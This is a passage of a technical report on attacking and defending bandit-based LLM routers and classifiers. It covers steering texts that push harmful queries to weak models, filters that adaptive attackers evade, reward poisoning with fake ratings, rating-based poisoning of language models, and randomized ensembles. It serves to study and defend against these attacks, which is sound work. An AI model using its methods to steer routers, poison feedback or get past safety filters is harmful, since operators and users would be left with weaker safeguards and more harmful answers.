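Research on contextual bandits outside model routing does cover attacks during learning. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, place an attacker between the environment and the bandit. The attacker can observe the true features and the bandit's choices, but not the rewards or the bandit's internal workings. It can change each feature by up to 0.3 before the bandit receives it, to make the bandit choose a bad arm. The attacker also learns, using its own bandit to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection.

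The victim chose among ten arms in each of 5,000 rounds, and the attacker altered the features in at most 200 of them (4 per cent). On data from the review site Yelp, the attack succeeded 79 and 77 per cent of the time against two algorithms that use optimism, as UCB does. It succeeded 66 per cent of the time against a form of Thompson sampling, and 58 and 53 per cent against two algorithms designed to resist corrupted data. Telikani and Gandomi attribute the lower rate for Thompson sampling to its random choices, which make a single altered input less likely to work. That is plausible, though 66 per cent is still a high success rate.

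R-NeuralUCB, the most resistant of the five, had an average regret of 673 over three datasets. Rewards were 0 or 1, so the 200 altered rounds can account for at most 200 of this directly. The rest combines regret from ordinary learning with regret from any lasting damage to what the bandit learned, and the two can't be separated using the total alone.

Telikani and Gandomi also prove a lower bound on regret that grows in proportion to the number of attacks, but it is less convincing than the experiments. The bound counts only attacked rounds in which the best arm's true reward exceeds the target arm's by more than 2Lε, where ε is the largest change to a feature and L limits how quickly rewards vary with the features. The attacker can narrow that gap by at most 2Lε, so a bandit with accurate reward estimates would still choose the best arm in those rounds.

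The experiments involve finding badly rated restaurants and films or fake news articles, and they use no language models. The attacker can also do more than an ordinary user of a model router, who sees only their own traffic and can change the features only by changing the text. The attacker is closer to an intruder who controls the component that computes the features. The results show that such an attacker can steer a bandit with occasional changes while it is still learning.

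### Filtering suspicious inputs

An obvious defence is to detect steering texts before they reach the router. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, takes little compute to calculate. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97 per cent of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal ones.

Even a filter this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one query in a thousand is an attack, a million queries include 1,000 attacks, of which the filter catches 970. It also flags about 30,000 normal queries, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms are real. The operator might send every flagged query to the weak model, which would limit the harm from false alarms and block attempts to reach the expensive model. But it would also help users who want their harmful requests sent to the weak model.

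The filter also failed once the attacker took it into account, catching none of the altered queries in the same test at the same threshold. The attack succeeded somewhat less often, but still rerouted 51 to 100 per cent of weak-model queries.

A capable language model could inspect or paraphrase every query instead. The extra call may cost as much as the router saves, and paraphrasing may make the answers worse.

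Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called RerouteGuard, a small trained classifier that compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less than any of the four routers needs. RerouteGuard detected nearly all attacks. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5 per cent in one place and below 4 per cent in another. The rate on genuinely complex queries was about 4 per cent.

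RerouteGuard's near-perfect detection may not extend to new attack methods, because the attack texts in training and testing came from the same three. The tests of how many attacks it stops covered only attempts to reach the strong model. When attackers with full knowledge of both the router and RerouteGuard adapted to the defence, 26 to 32 per cent of their attempts still succeeded, compared with 86 to 99 per cent without it. This is a substantial improvement, but an attacker who can try several texts would probably get through.

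Existing filters for harmful or manipulative prompts did much worse in the same study. One flagged nearly all normal queries, and another performed close to chance. A majority vote of the four routers did not help either, because texts that steered one router usually steered the others.

Operators can also watch for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often and give each user a separate threshold. Shafran and colleagues note that this defence penalises people with genuinely hard questions, needs a history for each user, and fails against an attacker who keeps opening new accounts.

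### Limiting what the writer can influence

A router could instead ignore the text and use only features that the user does not control, such as which application sent the request. For the mail service, this might mean choosing by the recipient's department. If the department provides no information about the message, the router can do no better than always calling E, and it loses the 15 points of accuracy it gained by reading the content.

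The attacker cannot change some other content features without giving up the attack. The fraudster can add text but cannot remove the links. A rule that sends every message with a link to E, however much text surrounds it, would defeat the padding. It would also cause more errors on ordinary messages that are mostly text with a few links. If 80 per cent of the message is text, E is right 69 per cent of the time and D 85 per cent.

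Choosing at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the input, also makes steering texts useless. If D and E each get half of all messages at random, a link message gets through 35 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the fraudster steers it to D. But the service would do better with E alone, which lets through only 15 per cent of link messages and is more accurate overall, at 75 per cent against 72.5 for the random mix. The argument for random choice concerns a different attack, in which inputs are crafted to fool a particular classifier. Randomness also gives little protection when the attacker can try again. If a router picks the weak model half the time, someone who sends the same harmful request five times has a 97 per cent chance of reaching that model at least once.

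For language models, the main cost of ignoring the input is money. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, consider a router that cannot tell queries apart. The cheap model is right on 90 per cent of them, the expensive one is right on 99 per cent at 25 times the price, and the operator wants 98 per cent overall. The share φ that must go to the expensive model satisfies

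0.90(1 − φ) + 0.99φ = 0.98

which gives φ = 88.9 per cent. The operator then pays almost as much as for the expensive model alone, with costs lower by a factor of only 1.12. Suppose instead that the router always knew which queries the cheap model would get right, and that the expensive model failed only on queries the cheap one also missed. It could reach the same 98 per cent by sending about 9 per cent of queries to the expensive model, and would cut costs by a factor of about 8. Real routers fall somewhere in between, so the less a router gains from reading the input, the cheaper it is to stop.

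### A minimum standard for every model

The last reply accepts that some steering will succeed and limits what it can achieve. If every model in the pool is safe enough to receive any input, reaching the weakest one gains the attacker little. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, if a share p of the harmful prompts goes to the weak model, the percentage of harmful answers is

76p + 10.4(1 − p)

With half the prompts going to each model, the total is about 43 per cent, and perfect steering raises it to 76. If the weak model's rate were 15 per cent instead, perfect steering would raise the total only from 12.7 to 15. Steering cannot raise the total above the weak model's rate under any router, including a bandit that keeps learning, and this limit does not depend on detecting the attack.

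An average is not enough for such a standard. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that answers 99 per cent of all queries correctly but gets every question of one critical kind wrong, such as a particular type of question about drug interactions. They propose a separate minimum for each kind of traffic or, where the strong model is mandatory, a fixed rule that sends that traffic there. Such a rule works only if the system can recognise the traffic, and an attacker may be able to disguise it. This problem does not arise if every model meets the standard for every kind of input.

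The standard should also cover prompts designed to get around safeguards. In the study by Kassem and colleagues, GPT-4o refused all the plain harmful requests but complied with 60 per cent of those reworded to be persuasive. A pool of only GPT-4o would still have had that weakness.

With a minimum standard, the operator must improve or give up the cheapest and most specialised models, which are often the reason for having a router. If the mail service required at least 60 per cent accuracy on both text and links, it would have to drop D, leaving it with E and the same 75 per cent accuracy as a router that ignores content. A minimum standard also does not stop users from steering queries to the expensive model, so the operator would still need a spending limit.

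## Feedback: missing labels and false rewards

Every selection rule learns only from the rewards it receives, so even the best rule will settle on the wrong model if those rewards are wrong. An attacker can benefit from missing or false rewards.

### Where rewards come from

In experiments, rewards usually come from true labels collected in advance. A deployed router seldom has such labels. Analysts can check labels, but they are expensive and review only a small share of the traffic. User ratings cost little, but few users give them, and anyone with an account can submit false ones. Another language model can score the answers, as in several of the router tests above, but an attacker may have helped write the text given to that model.

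Random errors in the feedback make the router learn more slowly but do not change which model it comes to favour. Suppose the mail service's analyst gets one verdict in ten wrong for either classifier. Classifier A, which is right on 95 per cent of messages, then seems right on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 per cent, and B falls from 90 to 82. A's lead shrinks from five points to four. The number of calls needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the router needs about 56 per cent more of them.

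Errors that favour one model are worse. A service without analysts might reward a classifier for agreeing with the majority, which means running all three. If B and C learned from the same data and always give the same answer, they form the majority on every message and score 100 per cent. If A's errors are independent of theirs, all three are right or all three are wrong on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent of messages, so A gets the lowest score even though it is the best classifier.

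### Late rewards

If customers report fraud two weeks after receiving it, a wording that fools the favourite classifier keeps working for those two weeks. A service that handles 1,000 messages a day will process 14,000 messages before it records the first error.

The router also needs a rule for pending results. Suppose it records a 1 for every message and changes that to a 0 if a complaint arrives. If a new classifier is 85 per cent accurate but half the complaints about it have yet to arrive, the router scores it at 92.5 per cent and ranks it above B. The router can avoid this bias by leaving out each result until its two weeks are over, but its record then always lags by two weeks.

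### When nobody checks what gets through

Many filters get feedback on only one kind of answer. The mail service quarantines messages that its classifier labels harmful, and analysts check the quarantine to release false alarms, but nobody checks the delivered messages. Theorists call this the apple tasting problem, after an inspector who can find out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it and then cannot sell it.

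Take two new detectors, F and G, each of which has handled 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 30 | 5 |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Share correct among checked messages | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy if unchecked messages count as correct | 97.0% | 99.5% |

F is more accurate than G and misses a fifth as many harmful messages, but G scores higher under both methods available to the router. The router therefore learns to favor G, the detector that is easier to evade.

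Now suppose fraudsters improve their wording until G catches only 10 harmful messages in 100. If unchecked messages count as correct, G's score stays at 99.5 per cent, because the messages it misses are never recorded as errors. A detector that flagged nothing would score 100 per cent. If only checked messages count, G's score falls to 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent, and the router may switch to F. The score falls because G makes fewer correct flags, while the 90 harmful messages it missed are still not counted. The router also has only 15 results per thousand messages to learn from.

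Analysts can correct this by checking a random sample of delivered messages. If they check 5 per cent, each error they find counts as 20, for the same reason that Exp3 divides a loss by the probability of observing it. On average this gives the correct totals of 40 errors for F and 55 for G. But analysts would find only about one missed fraud for every 2,000 messages F handles, so the estimates are noisy. Each detector would need to handle roughly 20,000 messages before the estimated difference between their error rates was twice its standard error.

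### Altering the rewards

Missing feedback helps an attacker who does nothing to the router. Reward poisoning is a direct attack on its record. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, set out the standard model, with an attacker between the arms and the router:

1. The router picks an arm.
2. The arm produces its true reward.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and may change the reward.
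4. The router receives the changed reward and updates its record.

The attacker succeeds if the router calls a target arm, which is not the best one, in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. The size of the attack is the total amount by which it changes the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the number of false reports.

In the mail service, a fraudster wants C to read every message, because C gets 15 per cent of them wrong and A only 5. One way to achieve this is to hide all of C's errors so that it seems perfect. UCB1 will then call C nearly every time, and hiding its errors will take about 148,000 false reports over a million messages.

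The fraudster needs far fewer false reports to make A and B look worse. If the fraudster reports 16 per cent of A's correct labels and 11 per cent of B's as errors, both seem right on 80 per cent of messages, five points below C. UCB1 then calls each of them only about 9,000 times in a million messages, and the fraudster files about 2,260 false reports on those calls. The router sends the other 982,000 messages to C and makes nearly 100,000 more errors than A would have made alone.

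Any rule with sublinear regret moves to the arm that looks best, so a small apparent lead for C is enough. Reducing that lead from five points to one means a smaller average change per call, but UCB1 then takes much longer to tell the classifiers apart, and the total rises to about 18,500 false reports.

The number of false reports the fraudster needs grows slowly with the number of messages, because UCB1 calls arms that look worse only about ln T times, up to a constant. Over ten million messages, the fraudster needs about 3,000 false reports, only a third more than for one million. The fraudster needs fewer false reports against a rule that explores less.

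This fraudster knew the true accuracies. Jun and colleagues show how to manage without them. After each call to another arm, the attacker lowers the new reward by just enough to put that arm's average below the target's average minus 2β(N), where N is the number of calls to the target and

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) ln(π²KN²/(3δ)))

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards (1/2 is always enough for rewards between 0 and 1), and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The margin is there in case the target has been lucky so far, and it shrinks as more of the target's rewards are observed.

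Against epsilon-greedy, this makes the router call the target whenever it isn't exploring, so the attacker needs false reports only for random calls to the other arms. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the number of these calls, and therefore of false reports, is of order ln T. With a constant ε of 0.1, the random calls never stop, and the fraudster would need about 5,000 false reports per million messages for as long as the attack lasted.

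Against UCB, the attacker adds a further margin Δ₀ to outweigh the exploration bonus. With high probability, the router then calls the other arms at most (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² ln T/Δ₀²) times, and the attacker's total change to the rewards is again of order ln T.

In Jun and colleagues' simulations with two arms, epsilon-greedy chose the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and 6 times without the attack. UCB chose the worse arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and 156 times without it. But the attacker could lower a reward by any amount, so one very low reward could rule out an arm for millions of rounds.

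Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the cost against UCB to order √(ln T). Suppose the router calls another arm n times, and that arm is better than the target by Δ. Keeping it out of use then costs roughly

nΔ + 3σ√(n ln T)

This is smallest when n is 1, so the attacker should attack strongly on the first call. If T is unknown, the attacker can use a margin that grows by 10 per cent with each call, and the router then calls the arm only about ln ln T times. Zuo also proved that any successful attack on UCB must change the rewards by a total of at least order √(ln T). For epsilon-greedy the total is at least order ln T, because it keeps making random calls regardless of past rewards. Zuo concludes that UCB is perhaps the easiest of the common rules to exploit.

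A router with rewards of 0 or 1 is safe from an attack that uses a single false reward. For the attack to work over a run of a million messages, the fraudster would have to report a reward of about −4.7 for A, which any system would reject.

### Attacks with valid ratings

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes a more realistic attacker, who can add false records, as someone with fake accounts might, but cannot change genuine feedback. Each false record must contain a valid reward.

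The attack starts once a better arm has had about ln T/δ₀² calls, where δ₀ is a parameter, and adds enough minimum ratings to pull that arm's average well below the target's. The false ratings also count as calls, which shrinks the arm's exploration bonus. UCB then avoids the arm without further interference.

For a million messages and δ₀ = 0.2, the fraudster would wait until A and B had 346 calls each. About 200 false errors for each would then keep both below C for the rest of the run. This attack needs far fewer false reports than the 2,260 above, because the router abandons A and B after a few hundred calls instead of 9,000. The published formula gives about 1,000 false errors for each, because its attacker doesn't know the true accuracies and allows for bad luck.

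Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with ten films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They generated ratings of 0 or 1 from each film's average and made the least popular film the target. Under attack, the router chose that film 99.68 per cent of the time across a million records. When the same number of false ratings came at random times, it chose the film 0.02 per cent of the time, probably because most of the false ratings arrived after the better films had built up many genuine ones. Splitting the false ratings into batches of at most ten, with pauses between them, worked as well as adding them all at once, so a simple limit on sudden bursts might not stop the attack.

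The router in this test accepted every record, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may filter or audit ratings. Their theorem also fits the test poorly, because its main condition requires the lowest possible rating to be far below the target's average, which is impossible with ratings of 0 and 1 at the noise level they assume. They also give a weaker condition that can hold once the target has a long enough record.

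### Exp3 is vulnerable too

Exp3's guarantee covers arbitrary losses, but it doesn't protect against false ones because it only compares the router with the best arm according to the losses the router receives. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) uses the guarantee to attack the router. The attacker picks a target arm for the router to choose, leaves that arm's losses unchanged, and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. The target is then the best arm according to the reported losses, so the guarantee ensures that the router finds it.

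For three classifiers and a million messages, Exp3's regret bound is about 2,570. Each call to A or B adds 0.85 to the false regret on average, since the reported loss is 1 and C's average loss is 0.15. The router can therefore make only about 3,020 such calls on average, and the fraudster needs at most about 2,900 false reports.

The attack works on any algorithm with sublinear regret, and the attacker needs to know only how fast the regret grows. If the target's losses can be close to 1 in every round, the attacker also has to lower them slightly. Against an algorithm with regret of order √T, the attacker's total change to the losses is then of order T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm can achieve a smaller order.

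They also point out that an attack may cause no regret. Suppose two companies supply equally accurate models and earn money for each call. If one uses false ratings to win all the traffic, the router's accuracy stays the same, so even an algorithm that guaranteed low regret under attack would not prevent the attack.

### Attacks that avoid detection

When an attacker holds down a good model's rewards, they no longer look like draws from one fixed distribution. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses this change to detect attacks. After each round, the router puts an interval of ±β(n) around the arm's average reward, where n is the arm's number of results so far. If no single value lies inside all of the arm's intervals, the router reports an attack. Without an attack, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

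Suppose A has an average of 0.95 after 2,000 genuine results. With δ = 0.05, the interval starts at 0.88. If false reports then lower the average to 0.80 over 20,000 results, the new interval ends at 0.825, below 0.88, so the test raises the alarm.

This works only because A had an honest record before the attack. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that an attack on UCB1 or epsilon-greedy is unlikely to be both successful and undetected if the first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than β(1). Otherwise, a careful attacker can keep the averages within the intervals and still succeed with high probability. In the mail service, β(1) is 1.63 and no reward can exceed 1, so the result offers no guarantee against a fraudster who starts early. The test also assumes that accuracies stay fixed, so it would raise the same alarm if senders changed their wording and A really got worse.

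### Who could do this to a router

Jun and colleagues consider an attacker inside the operator's systems. Large services choose arms, collect rewards and update the rule in separate components. The attacker could alter rewards where the service matches them to choices, or where it passes them on for learning. The attacker might also be able to change the router directly, but a few thousand false rewards are harder to notice than a change to the router.

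An intruder between the router and the models could change which model runs without altering the rewards. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) show that an attacker can steer UCB to a target arm this way by changing on the order of ln T choices over T rounds. Whenever the router calls a different arm, the attacker runs the arm that seems worst instead, and the router records the poor result under the arm it called. The attack cannot promote the worst arm with so few changes, because it cannot make any other arm look worse. The fraudster could therefore use it to steer the mail to B but not to C, the worst model.

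Ordinary users have less power. Ma and Zhou mention fake reviews and click fraud, but a restaurant reviewer can choose which restaurant to rate. A user of a model router can usually rate only the answer they received, and may not know which model wrote it. Someone who marks every answer as bad lowers all the models' ratings alike. To promote one model, they have to recognise it, perhaps by its style or its answers to test questions.

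False ratings can also affect the language models themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), an attacker prompts a model so that it sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants, then rates those answers up and the others down. After training on a few hundred such ratings, the model's behaviour changed for other users, even when the training data also included honest ratings. These ratings affect the model only through training, whereas a bandit router adds each rating directly to a model's record.

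A router that receives no feedback after deployment can still learn from false data during training. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful queries sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the router's training data. They think this might allow a backdoor attack, in which someone plants training examples to control the router's later choices. The finding is not evidence that anyone had planted such examples.

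As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested reward poisoning on a deployed or realistic model router. Shafran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues attack routers through their inputs, and Zeng and colleagues use film ratings rather than a router. The costs given for the mail service are calculated from theory, and a real service might filter out many of the false reports.

### Algorithms that tolerate some false rewards

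Another line of research limits the total size of the false rewards and studies how much regret they can cause. Most papers call this total C, but this report uses Γ because C already denotes a classifier.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme started this work in 2018 with a weaker attacker, who must falsify rewards before the router draws its arm. Their algorithm runs several copies of a procedure that eliminates bad arms, and each copy gets about half as many rounds as the one before. A copy that handles one message in a thousand receives only about a thousandth of the false rewards. Because it sees so few, it can overrule the copies that handle more messages. The algorithm's regret bound is the ordinary one multiplied by Γ and other factors. In 2019, Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved this to a bound that only adds a term proportional to Γ.

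*Tsallis-INF* (2018) describes an algorithm like Exp3 that lowers a model's probability with the inverse square of its estimated loss instead of exponentially. It needs no advance knowledge of whether the rewards are false. Its regret stays logarithmic as long as 2Γ is no more than about Σ (ln T + 3)/Δᵢ + 1/Δₘᵢₙ, where Δₘᵢₙ is the smallest gap. For the mail service with a million messages, Γ can be as high as about 260. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightened the bound.

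These algorithms depend on the attacker not knowing the router's random choice. To make A seem right on only 80 per cent of messages, an attacker who acts before the choice has to falsify A's result on about 150,000 of a million messages, whether or not the router calls A. An attacker who sees the choice needs only about 1,360 false reports on A. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that these defences fail against an attacker who sees the choice, because they rely on randomness to hide it.

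Wang, Zuo and colleagues use wider margins of error instead. Their method assumes a known limit, Γ, on the total of the false rewards, which can therefore shift the average of N results by at most Γ/N. The router adds Γ/N to the usual margin and drops a model only when its average is further behind than chance and false rewards together could explain.

This caution causes extra errors even when nobody attacks. If the mail service allows for 500 false reports in a million messages, it drops B after about 63,000 calls instead of 30,000, and C after 23,000 instead of 7,400, which adds about 3,250 errors. This method's regret bound is of order Σ ln T/Δᵢ + KΓ. Wang, Zuo and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an attack that causes regret of order KΓ, so no algorithm can remove that term.

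If Γ is unknown, the situation is much worse. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows why with two arms. In one world, the first arm always gives a reward of 1/4 and the second 1/8. A router whose regret is at most R without attacks can call the second arm at most 8R times, because each call adds 1/8 to its regret. In another world, the second arm gives 3/8, but an attacker lowers this to 1/8 whenever the router calls it. The router receives the same rewards as in the first world, so it again calls the second arm at most 8R times. Each change is 1/4, so changes totaling at most 2R are enough to make the router miss the better arm almost always. This limit is smaller for a router with lower regret without attacks.

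The table shows the regret that false rewards can add over a million messages with three classifiers. The figures come from the terms in the bounds that depend on Γ (Γ, KΓ and KΓ²) and leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only the approximate scale.

| False rewards | Attacker acts before the draw, total unknown | Attacker sees the choice, total known | Attacker sees the choice, total unknown |
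|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | no useful limit |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | no useful limit |

Always calling C would cause 100,000 extra errors, so a bound above that figure guarantees nothing. In the last column, the bound passes 100,000 when only about one reward in 5,000 is false. Even with a known total, false reports on 1 per cent of messages allow 30,000 extra errors, more than half as many as always using B would cause.

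### Keeping a record that users cannot change

Since no algorithm can tolerate a large Γ, the operator has to keep it small, for example by limiting how many ratings each account can submit. If the limit is five, 2,260 false reports require about 450 accounts. But an attacker who times the reports well needs only about 400 reports, from about 80 accounts.

A service can also collect rewards that users cannot influence. Zeng and colleagues note that honest results for arms the router did not choose dilute the false ones. If such results keep arriving at a steady rate, they add, the total amount of false reward an attacker needs may grow in proportion to T. The mail service could draw 1 per cent of its messages at random, run all three classifiers on them in the background, and have analysts label them. Over a million messages, this gives 10,000 trusted results per classifier, enough to estimate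 each accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The service could then rank A, B and C without any user ratings. The random draw also includes delivered messages, so it solves the problem of one-sided feedback.

This requires 10,000 analyst checks and about 2 per cent more classifier calls. A router that chooses by content would need more checks. With fifty clusters of equal size, each would have only 200 trusted results per classifier, too few to tell reliably whether A or B is better. The analysts also have to recognise the fraud. If a message fools both them and the classifier, the classifier's label would still be recorded as correct.

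## Random selection against inputs crafted to fool a classifier

An evasion attack can succeed even when every reward in the router's record is correct. If a fraudster finds a wording that the mail service's usual classifier labels harmless, the message gets through. One defence is to choose the classifier at random, so the fraudster cannot know which one the service will use.

A randomized ensemble picks one classifier at random for each input, with fixed probabilities. Like a bandit router, it calls only that classifier, but it does not learn from the results.

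Its adversarial risk is the expected share of inputs on which an attacker with a stated budget can cause an error. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define this risk for any classifier whose answers are random. For an ensemble that draws classifier fᵢ with probability αᵢ, it is

η(α) = E[ max_δ Σᵢ αᵢ 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

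where x is the input, y is its true label, and δ can be any change within the budget. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker may also leave the input alone, so ordinary errors count too.

The attacker in this formula knows all the classifiers and their probabilities but chooses δ before the draw. An attacker who knew the result of the draw could tailor δ to the chosen classifier. The risk would then be the average of the classifiers' separate risks, which is never lower than the risk of the most robust one. The ensemble can therefore improve on its most robust classifier only if the attacker doesn't know the draw when choosing δ.

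### A game with two classifiers

For example, a fraudster facing two new classifiers, H and J, might have one wording of a message that fools H and another that fools J, but none that fools both.

| | Router draws H | Router draws J |
|---|---|---|
| Wording against H | gets through | stopped |
| Wording against J | stopped | gets through |

If the router always calls H, the fraudster uses the wording that fools H and succeeds every time. If it draws H and J with equal probability, either wording succeeds only half the time, even though neither classifier is more robust.

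Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The fraudster can also choose at random. Picking each wording half the time succeeds 50 per cent of the time whatever the router's probabilities are, so the fraudster does not need to know them. When both sides choose evenly, neither can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own.

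If a single wording fools both classifiers, the message always gets through, and randomness gains nothing.

### When the router has a favourite

Suppose the router has learned that H is better on ordinary mail and calls it 95 per cent of the time. The fraudster uses the wording that fools H and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Compared with always calling H, this reduces the fraudster's success by 5 percentage points, whereas an even draw would reduce it by 50, so favouring H loses nine tenths of the protection.

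The bandit rules described earlier tend to choose one model most of the time when it is clearly better. This matters for designs such as Apollon, an intrusion detector that relies on a bandit's choices being unpredictable.

Spreading the calls evenly causes more errors on ordinary messages. If H is right on 95 per cent of them and J on 90, an even draw makes 7.5 errors per hundred, compared with 5.25 for the router that calls H 95 per cent of the time. But the even draw stops 45 more of every hundred messages crafted as in the game. It therefore makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 4.8 per cent of all messages are crafted this way. If a missed fraud counts as much as ten ordinary errors, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent.

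Below the threshold, the service does better on average by favouring H, even though H is then easy to target. Learning to prefer the best model and staying unpredictable pull the probabilities in opposite directions. (These figures assume that the router's probabilities stay the same under attack, which repeated play would change.)

### One mix for all messages

Perdomo and Singer's game concerns a single input, but a router that picks a classifier at random without reading the input must use the same probabilities for every input. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows that with two classifiers, every input belongs to one of five groups. The table gives an example with made-up shares of inputs in each group.

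| What the fraudster can do | Messages per 100 | Errors, always H | Errors, even draw | Errors, H 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either one, but not with the same wording | 30 | 30 | 15 | 28.5 |
| Fool both with one wording | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fool only H | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Fool only J | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Fool neither | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 | 49 |

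Alone, H has an adversarial risk of 0.5 and J has 0.6. Choosing between them with equal probability lowers the risk to 0.4, even though J is the weaker classifier. Going back to calling H 95 per cent of the time loses nine tenths of the improvement over H alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that an even draw beats both classifiers exactly when the share of messages in the first row is larger than the difference between the two risks. Here, 0.30 is well above 0.10. The risk of the even draw is then

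½ (η_H + η_J − p)

where p is the share in the first row. This gives ½ (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3) = 0.4.

If 25 of the 30 messages in the first row moved to the second, the separate risks would stay the same, but the even draw would have a risk of 0.525, and the service would do better with H alone. Real classifiers often resemble this second example, because a change that fools one tends to fool others.

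The theorem also implies that, with two classifiers, the lowest risk always comes from either an even draw or a single classifier. A mix such as 90 to 10 can at most tie with one of these. With three, the best mix is always one classifier alone, an even draw between two or all three, or one classifier half the time and the other two a quarter each. A bandit's probabilities shift gradually with the results, so they would match one of these mixes only by coincidence.

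### The lowest possible risk

How low can the risk go if only the separate risks are known? Dbouk and Shanbhag sort the classifiers from the lowest risk, η₁, to the highest and prove that no set of probabilities can achieve a risk below

min over k of ηₖ / k

Suppose the service adds a third classifier, L, and the risks are 0.5 for H, 0.6 for J and 0.9 for L. The candidates are 0.5/1 = 0.5, 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.9/3 = 0.3, so the minimum is 0.3.

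The proof starts from the most favourable case, in which no wording fools two classifiers at once. On 50 per cent of messages, the fraudster can fool any one of the three. On another 10 per cent, only J and L are vulnerable, and on another 30 per cent only L. The fraudster always targets the vulnerable classifier with the highest probability. If the router draws H and J equally often and never L, the risk is

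0.5 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.3

Drawing each of the three with probability 1/3 gives the same result, so L adds nothing even in the best case. If L's own risk were above 0.9, including it in a uniform draw would do worse than leaving it out.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on the risk of a router that calls one classifier most of the time. If it calls H 95 per cent of the time and J the rest, its risk is at least 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.48. But a bandit that learns from ordinary mail picks the most accurate classifier, which may not be the most robust. If the bandit calls L 95 per cent of the time and H the rest, its risk is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

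A randomized ensemble is also never riskier than its worst member, whose risk here is 0.9. If all the members are about equally robust, drawing at random can therefore do little harm.

### Attacks that miss changes that exist

Researchers can't check every possible change to an image or a message, so they estimate adversarial risk by running an attack algorithm. If the algorithm misses a harmful change, the defence seems more robust than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that a standard attack can miss such changes when used on randomized ensembles.

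The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and moves the result back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The version for randomized ensembles increases the average loss over all the classifiers, weighted by each classifier's probability of being selected.

PGD on the average loss can underestimate how often an attacker could fool a randomly chosen classifier. Suppose an input has two features and the attacker may move it a total distance of 1. Classifier H makes an error if the input moves 0.8 to the right, and J makes an error if it moves 0.8 upwards. Fooling both would take a distance of √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, which exceeds the limit, but the attacker can fool either one. If H and J are equally likely to be chosen, the attacker can therefore succeed 50 per cent of the time.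 PGD on the average loss moves the input diagonally. At a distance of 1, the input has gone 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, which fools neither classifier, so the measured success rate is zero.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that avoids this. It works through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable:

1. It finds the nearest point at which the current classifier would change its answer.
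2. It adds a move in that direction to the change made so far and rescales the total to fit the budget.
3. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

For linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, ARC provably finds a harmful change whenever one exists, though not necessarily the most harmful one. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure with linear approximations, and the proof no longer applies.

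They tested ARC on ensembles trained by a 2020 method called BAT. It combines a robust network with a second one trained on the images that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 of 255 steps, one type of network gave these results:

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robust network alone | PGD | 45.7% |
| BAT ensemble of two | PGD on the average loss | 61.1% |
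| BAT ensemble of two | ARC | 40.7% |

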